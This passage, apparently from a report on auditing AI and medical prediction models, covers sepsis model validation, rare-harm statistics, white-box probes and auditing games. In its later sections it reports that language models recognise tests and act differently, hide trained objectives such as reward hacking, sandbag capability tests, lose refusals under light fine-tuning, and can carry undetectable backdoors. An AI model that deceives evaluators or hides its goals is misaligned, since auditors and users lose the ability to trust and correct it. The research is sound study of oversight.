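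Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also left out scores from after staff had first ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model had less data at that early stage, which may explain part of the drop. Still, a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis would have learned nothing useful from the model's ranking of patients.

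### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. Work on it had started in February 2021, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, so the Michigan study did not prompt it. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

The updated version of Epic's sepsis model is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases,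 13% of flagged patients had sepsis. That is about the same share as in the 2021 study, but the new model found far more of the cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, however.

The 2021 result therefore no longer describes Epic's current product. It still had some practical importance in August 2025, when Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new one.

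False alarms remain a problem, and their apparent number depends on how they are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an untuned copy of the second version at three Boston-area hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy at nine hospitals in another health system, Mass General Brigham.

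| Test of version 2 | What the researchers counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | One score per hospital stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Scores throughout the stay, each compared with the next eight hours | 0.62 |
| Dutta and colleagues | One score per stay, Sepsis-3 definition | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | One score per stay, definition based on Medicare's quality reporting | 0.94 |
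| Dutta and colleagues | One score per stay, public health surveillance definition | 0.85 |

Counting one score per stay makes the model look better than a stricter count does. Half the patients without sepsis in Tuttle and colleagues' data left within five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. Staff also have to deal with alerts as they arrive, and on the stricter count there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six on the per-stay count. Local training may help a good deal, since Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 when they compared individual scores with outcomes over the following eight hours. These figures measure different things, and an auditor has to choose the measure that matches how staff will use the alerts.

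### Why a result may not carry over to another hospital

The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% if it had used Emory's threshold. Each site had tuned the model to its own data, so strictly speaking they were running four different models.

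Patients also differed between hospitals. The model seemed to do better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres where patients developed it later, during complicated stays. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the first version, which performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

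How useful a model is can depend as much on a hospital's routines as on its patients. Epic advises against relying on the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. At Emory, the share was about 10%. A hospital whose laboratory is slow to return blood counts would get less use from the same software.

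Even if a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every hospital, a smaller share of its alerts will be correct where the disease is rarer. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 42 true alerts and 93 false ones, so 31% of alerts are correct. Where only 2% develop it, the same number of patients produce 12 true alerts and 98 false ones, so 11% are correct.

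For these reasons, Wong and colleagues want each hospital to validate the model locally. One way is to run it for a few months without showing staff its scores, as Tuttle and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues did. Validation takes people who understand both medicine and statistics, and Liu and colleagues report concerns in Britain and Australia that few clinicians have the right training. A small hospital may have to rely on another hospital's results, and should at least look for one with similar patients.

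### How many clean tests a rare harm requires

Sepsis is common enough for researchers to count the model's failures in the thousands. Some harms are so rare that an auditor may see none at all. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of passing all *n* tests falls to 5%. It is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 tests if one fails.

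According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the same rule when a suspected side effect did not appear in any trial. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 X-rays in a test came from patients over 80, finding no errors puts the upper bound on the error rate for that age group at about 10%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, that the system stays the same, and that the auditor would notice a failure. Ten X-rays of one patient are closer to one test than to ten. Tests on adults do not bound the failure rate for children, and tests at one hospital do not bound it at another with different scanners or patients. After a software update, the auditor has to restart the count unless there is good reason to think the change could not affect the harm in question. On noticing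 failures, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever a drug study reports none.

Published results for frontier models often do not fit these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero results. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a success if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. Auditors cannot simply use any of these counts as *n* in the formula. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is even less informative, since it could mean 0 out of 20 or, after rounding, 4 out of 1,000.

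*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the limit as a theorem about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any number of tests, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Auditors can sometimes get round this by counting more things as harm, such as borderline answers. This raises the rate, possibly enough for the test to detect it, but the result then applies to the broader category.

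### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital group that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would expect about ten instances of a 1-in-10,000 failure, far more than most audits are likely to find. Monitoring a system in use can therefore reveal harms that are too rare to show up in testing beforehand, as long as somebody recognises and reports them.

Testing behaviour can also show when an old test result no longer holds. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons learned from misaligned algorithms* (2022) recounts an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that a sepsis algorithm had become much less accurate as the mix of patients changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy can fall in this way even if the software stays the same. Dutta and colleagues checked for such drift by calculating the AUC weekly, and found none during their five-and-a-half-month study.

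Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers agree in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance. If the system falls below it, the hospital stops using the system at once and doesn't have to argue about what to do while patients are at risk. They also want users to report errors that staff caught in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

Monitoring needs correct answers to compare with the outputs, but in ordinary care there may be nobody collecting them. The system can also influence those answers. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts a patient as possibly infected if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates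 after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Running the model silently would have prevented this influence, but their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts reduced deaths. In 2021 Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked the first version of the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality, but something else may have caused the reduction.

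### When a model recognises the test

Auditors can't assume that a language model behaves the same way in tests as in use, though they have little reason to doubt this of an X-ray classifier. Recent language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, perhaps because a scenario is too neat or resembles published tests, and may then behave differently. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

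A model may recognise a test without behaving better during it. But suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real conversations, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Its failure rate in testing will be 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of completing 300 tests without a failure, compared with 5% for a model that behaves the same way in tests as in use. After 300 tests without a failure, the auditor's formula would still give an upper bound of 1%, but only on the failure rate in testing.

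If the model recognised every test, even 30,000 clean results would not bound its rate of harm in use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, that strategy shapes all the results, which limits how much different kinds of evaluation can reveal together. Auditors can try to make their tests harder to tell from real use, or study records of real use instead. If the developer gives them access, they can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests.

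## What does access to a model's internals add?

An auditor with white-box access can record a model's activations as it runs and can alter the model. Auditors can use this access to look for signs that a language model recognises a test, find out what information a model has picked up from its inputs, search for inputs that make it fail, and restore abilities that its developer trained it not to show. Researchers disagree about how much these methods add to ordinary testing, and several teams tried to measure this in 2026.

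### What an auditor does with the weights and activations

The simplest tool is a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the activations of the large one. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the pneumonia model picks up the make of the scanner. The auditor runs 2,000 X-rays through the model, half from each of two makes, and records the activations at one layer, say 500 numbers per image. The probe can be as simple as a weighted sum of these numbers:

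*s* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₀₀*a*₅₀₀ + *b*

The *a*'s are the activations. The auditor's software chooses the *w*'s and *b* so that *s* is high for one make of scanner and low for the other. If *s* also separates the two makes on new images, that layer contains information about the scanner.

This does not show that the make of scanner affects the diagnosis, since a network can carry information it never uses. To test this, the auditor can edit the activations to remove the difference between the two makes, let the model finish its calculation, and see whether the diagnoses change.

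A probe that fails can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and check them for pandering. If no probe could predict from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, because it could not adapt its answers to the difference. In practice, the auditor learns only that the probes tried so far have failed, and a more complicated one might succeed.

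Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder allows a more open search. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of components, called features. Researchers label each feature according to the inputs that activate it, using labels such as "criticism of government". They can then see which features are active when the model produces a particular answer.

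The weights also make it much quicker to find inputs that cause failure. An auditor can use them to calculate the gradient, which lists, for each pixel of an X-ray, how much the model's score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Slightly changing many pixels, each in the direction that makes the score worse, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. An auditor without the weights has to estimate the gradient by changing pixels and watching the score, if the company reveals the score. For an image with a million pixels, changing them one at a time would take about a million queries, compared with one calculation using the weights.

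Text is harder to search in this way because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues describe ways around this, some of which produce strings of apparent gibberish that get past a chatbot's safety training and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Auditors can also alter the activations directly instead of searching for an input. If the model still behaves well, they have better grounds for confidence, but a failure may not correspond to anything a user could type. Searches for worst cases probably matter more for a public chatbot, which some users deliberately attack, than for an X-ray model inside a hospital, where an unusual patient or scanner is more likely to cause errors.

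An auditor who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it a little further, can check whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid that training. If a few examples are enough to make a model give detailed instructions, it very probably had the knowledge already. Such a finding matters most when other people could also fine-tune the model, for instance because the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, or because someone steals the weights.

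### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

The current debate about auditors' access largely goes back to a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. At the time, outside audits of the leading models were almost entirely black-box, as far as the public knew. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft AI Act, Google had told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

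Their main objection to black-box tests is that a system has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and may miss a rare input that triggers a failure. The results also depend on the auditor's choice of tests, which a developer can exploit. If the developer of the pneumonia model learned which 200 images an auditor would use, it could train the model to get those images right without fixing the underlying fault.

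Another objection is that black-box access does not let an auditor separate the effects of a system's parts. A commercial chatbot may combine a language model with separate filters that block certain questions and answers. An auditor who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. The difference matters if another company later builds a product on the same model without the filters.

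Black-box access also does little to help an auditor explain a failure. A language model's stated reasons for an answer often do not match the process that produced it. Without knowing the cause, a developer can do little except train the model on the failed cases, which may leave the fault in place or introduce new ones.

Cen and Alur put more weight on the advantages of black-box tests. An auditor can attribute an observed mistake to the system with certainty, whereas the meaning of a pattern in the weights is open to argument. The same test also works on very different models and does not need rewriting when a developer changes its training methods. They accept that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. They consider black-box access the minimum and think the claim under test should determine how much more access an auditor gets.

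That rule seems sensible, but applying it requires knowing how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of audit. Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not measure this.

### Three simulated audits

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues set out to measure what access to a model's internals adds. They describe an auditor's resources with three quantities: *ℓ*, how much of the model's calculation the auditor can see; *n*, the number of queries; and *p*, which represents computing power and is the size of the neural network the auditor uses to analyse the results. They also call this network a probe, even at the lowest level of access, where it sees only the model's outputs.

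The researchers train probes on cases where they know the right answer and score them on cases that the probes have not seen. They repeat this for every combination of resources, which gives a performance surface:

*P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*) = the best score achieved with those resources by any of the probe designs tried

Two combinations with the same *P* are interchangeable. If a company refuses to reveal a layer, for example, the surface shows whether extra queries would make up for the missing access. Each value of *P* is a lower bound, because a better auditor might achieve a higher value with the same resources.

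The auditor first gets the model's answer, then the raw scores or probabilities behind it, then the hidden layers (those between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues simulated three audits with access in this order.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Adjustable numbers in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
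| Detect a substituted response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model flags 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is 0.10. More access reduced the average error in estimates of this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 adjustable numbers, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10.

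The likely reason is that the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor's main difficulty is collecting enough of them. Much of what a hospital wants to know also concerns outputs, such as how often a model misses pneumonia in women. For such questions, an auditor would probably learn more from another thousand well-labelled X-rays than from the model's activations.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's response to a different input. A developer might hide a bias this way by returning the answer for a similar person from another group. To make the substitution hard to spot, the simulation used the closest input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

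Goyal and colleagues measured how reliably a probe scores substituted responses above honest ones, using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Every probe given only the model's predictions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or number of queries, because a "yes" or "no" answer contains no information about the input that produced it.

Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains details that later layers discard. Together these raised the average to about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly for probes with access to the hidden layers. An auditor with a full copy of the weights would not need a probe for this task. They could run the query through the copy and compare the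 answers, as long as the copy was the same as the model on sale.

The third task used language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The researchers took transcripts from a public dataset in which a model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes' input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

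Access mattered most here, although nearly all the benefit came from a single layer. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

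The value of access also varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral's model. For Mistral's model, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

All these results are for the type of lie the researchers had trained the probes on. They also tried the probes on other types, such as replies in which a model denied knowing the answer after a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the original type and 0.67 on the new ones. On one new type, where a model under similar pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

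More transcripts of the original type generally made performance on the new types slightly worse, and more access had the same effect for some types. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie, which may be absent when a lie arises in another way. An auditor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.99 for a lie detector that would miss much of what the public would call lying.

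The experiments did not include an audit of a real company. The small classifiers had five inputs and used artificial data, so they were very different from a medical product, and the lies came from a benchmark. "More access" meant seeing more of the calculation, but the probes could not use gradients to search for failures, and the auditor could not fine-tune the models. The results therefore do not test some of the main techniques behind Casper and colleagues' argument.

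### Searching for behaviour that someone has planted

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other groups try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a language model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

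*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. This is weak evidence about the value of the internals alone, though it is often cited in support of white-box access. The game involved only one model and four teams, and the successful teams could also look for clues in the training data. In another game that year, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

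People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version for AI agents. They trained copies of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers showed it. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

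The investigator was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each trial, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 trials on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
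| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to use in its reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box. A second language model wrote the varied passages, prompts and openings, and the investigator then read the results. These tools worked because a model trained to hide something when it replies as an assistant may reveal it when it writes in another role. The model that praised Anthropic researchers, for instance, tended to write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Those messages were enough for the agent to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped to find this behaviour.

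Honesty steering adds a pattern to a model's activations that is meant to make the model more honest. It often made the models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these. Other white-box tools did better, but only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

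Sparse autoencoders were useful in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered the scepticism in one of 16 attempts. With sparse autoencoders it succeeded in eight, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. Two of the black-box tools were more effective, with 15 successes each.

The agent also missed available evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent or a human expert might have followed the hint, so the low success rates of white-box tools partly reflect the agent's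 limitations.

These results suggest that an auditor with a limited budget should try all the cheaper methods before studying activations. The auditor may still need more than a public chat window, because the best tools required control over the format of the model's input, which a company may not offer. The task was also easier than a real audit in some respects, since the agent knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a narrow behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually.

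### Turning activations into text

One problem with features is that somebody has to interpret them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that describes activations in ordinary English. One language model turns a set of activations into a short text, and a second has to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The researchers train the two together, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals.

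Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Some of the tool's descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output did not mention this, so an auditor who read only the output would have missed these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data that may have helped the human teams in 2025.

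The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the descriptions include invented details. An auditor can check a claim that the user is a nurse against the conversation, but has no text for checking a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The tool that writes the descriptions is itself a full language model, so it may also be adding plausible guesses.

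Anthropic's researchers tried to corroborate the findings by other methods, such as making test scenarios more realistic to see whether the signs of suspicion weakened. This evidence is useful but indirect. Researchers know the correct answer for certain only when they have planted the flaw themselves, and auditors most need the tool for flaws that nobody planted.

### How far interpretability now reaches

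Interpretability is the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proven difficult. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Turning a network's activations into text is going better, and such tools are the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

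A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Neither team has concluded that internals are unimportant. Lindsey argues that auditors and developers need white-box methods more than before, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

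Probes may be the most practical tool for such monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking and need little enough computation to run while a model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Anyone relying on such a probe should also ask how well it detects kinds of cheating absent from its training examples, because the lie detectors did badly on new lies.

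Some researchers are more hopeful that models can be fully explained. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the common view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, the unit that produces a single activation. In a well-known example, a neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames such mixtures mostly on the design of early models and on weak research tools. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer. After ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, they could easily interpret at least 99% of them.

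Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, auditors could study a network directly, without first training an autoencoder to separate its activity into interpretable features. But they would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together.

Most of this work happens inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic has released its text-producing tool for some open models, so outsiders can check how well it works on those. They would need Anthropic's cooperation to use it on Claude, and AI companies are reluctant to give outsiders access to their models' internals, partly to protect trade secrets.

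### Claims that white-box inspection can support

White-box evidence is strongest for claims that something exists. An auditor can show that a certain input makes a model fail, that a little fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability, or that removing information about the scanner from the pneumonia model's activations changes its diagnoses. Another auditor with the same access can repeat these experiments, and they don't require a full understanding of the network.

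Claims that something is absent are much harder to support. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a language model has a hidden behaviour. The auditor uses a method that finds such behaviours 58% of the time, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(hidden behaviour | nothing found) = (0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

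The audit has roughly halved the auditor's estimate of the probability of a flaw. The average success rate was 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. At that rate, the probability would fall only to about 8%. Both probability estimates assume that a real flaw would be as easy to find as a planted one, but nobody knows whether that is true. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer could plant some flaws that no auditor could feasibly detect.

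An auditor can report that a search using stated methods found no hidden objective, preferably along with how often those methods find objectives planted deliberately. No auditor can yet certify that a large language model has no hidden objective or will never deceive its users. A lie detector supports claims only about the kinds of lies it has been tested on, and a description of a model's activations is a hypothesis that needs to be checked by other means.

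For a medical model, the internals are most useful after ordinary testing has found a problem. If the pneumonia model misses many cases at one hospital, its outputs may not show whether the cause is the scanner, the patients or how staff position them. An auditor who uses the internals to trace the errors to the scanner can warn every other hospital with the same make before the model misses cases there.

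## What does access to the training data add?

If an auditor has traced the pneumonia model's missed cases to one make of scanner, the training data may show how the fault arose. Nearly all the training images from that make might have come from a clinic that screened healthy job applicants, in which case the model could have learned to treat the look of those images as a sign of health. An auditor with the data could have noticed this imbalance before anyone ran the model, by counting how many images from each make of scanner showed pneumonia.

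### What a data audit checks

The auditor asks who collected each part of the data, when and where, and whether the patients consented or the developer had some other legal right to use their records. The auditor also counts how many patients from each group are in the data, because large totals can hide small subgroups. A set of 100,000 X-rays might include 50,000 from women but only 40 from women over 80 with pneumonia, which gives the model few examples of how the disease looks in that group.

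Each training example has a label, the answer that the model learns to predict. For pneumonia, the label might be one radiologist's opinion, the result of a later laboratory test, or a billing code. A model trained on one of these may do badly when judged by another, as Epic's first sepsis model did. To check the labels, an auditor can ask independent radiologists to re-read a random sample of the images, then count how often their readings differ from the labels.

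Overlap between the training and test data inflates test results, because a model may have memorized examples from its training data. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test X-rays come from patients who also appear in the training data, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 90% of the others. The developer would report 91.8% accuracy for a model that achieves 90% on new patients. An auditor with both datasets can find the overlap by matching patient numbers or searching for near-identical images.

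Auditors also look for shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. They can compare the labels across hospitals, scanners and years. They can also black out the lungs in every image and train a small model on what remains. If that model still predicts pneumonia well, the data very probably contain a shortcut.

### When cost stood in for need

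Many US health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm. It calculated each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

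Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had, for example, higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. This happened because the developer had used the cost of each patient's care in the coming year as the training label, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate these patients' needs.

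An auditor who tested how well the algorithm predicted its target, cost, would have passed it. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. This test would have been a normal choice, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model.

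Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the gap with a different behavioural test, which compared the scores with patients' health. That test alone would not have explained the gap. An auditor might have guessed that the training data included too few Black patients and asked the developer to add more. That would probably have achieved little, because the new records would have had the same misleading label.

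Because the researchers knew the label, they could try others. They trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients and looked at who scored in the top 3%.

| What the algorithm learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs due to the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
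| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The developer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and left the rest of the training process unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper also reports a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients who qualified automatically, but that figure comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the gap closed, not from the corrected algorithm.

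The researchers audited the algorithm without a contract and had no contact with the developer until they had finished. They did not need the developer's national training set. They had the algorithm's inputs and scores for their own sample of patients, along with those patients' health records. They also knew what the algorithm predicted, which a developer could disclose in one sentence. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) now has evaluators ask whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

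### When the X-rays came from two sources

Early in the pandemic, several research teams reported that their models detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2021 (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021).

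The first dataset they built was typical of the field. It combined 408 X-rays from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 from a single US hospital. All the COVID-19 images came from the online collection. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, would therefore help a model predict the diagnosis.

The models had an AUC of 0.99 on new images from the same two sources, but only 0.76 on images from another hospital system. The researchers then trained models on a second dataset that seemed safer, because one research team had published all of it and all the images came from one region. Those models had an AUC of 0.995 on images from the same sources and 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

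The paper's description of the second dataset suggests one reason. In 58.1% of the images with COVID-19, but only 4.7% of the others, the X-ray beam had entered through the patient's chest instead of the back, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand. A rule that used only the direction of the beam would have an AUC on this dataset of:

(1 + 0.581 − 0.047) / 2 ≈ 0.77

The rule uses no information about the lungs. An auditor could have found this with a spreadsheet.

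These models would have looked nearly perfect if tested on images from the same sources as their training data. A test at a new hospital would have shown that they were much less accurate than reported, but not why. It could also have overstated their accuracy, because some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, for example, a model that recognised a patient's sex would keep some of its apparent accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external validation is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease.

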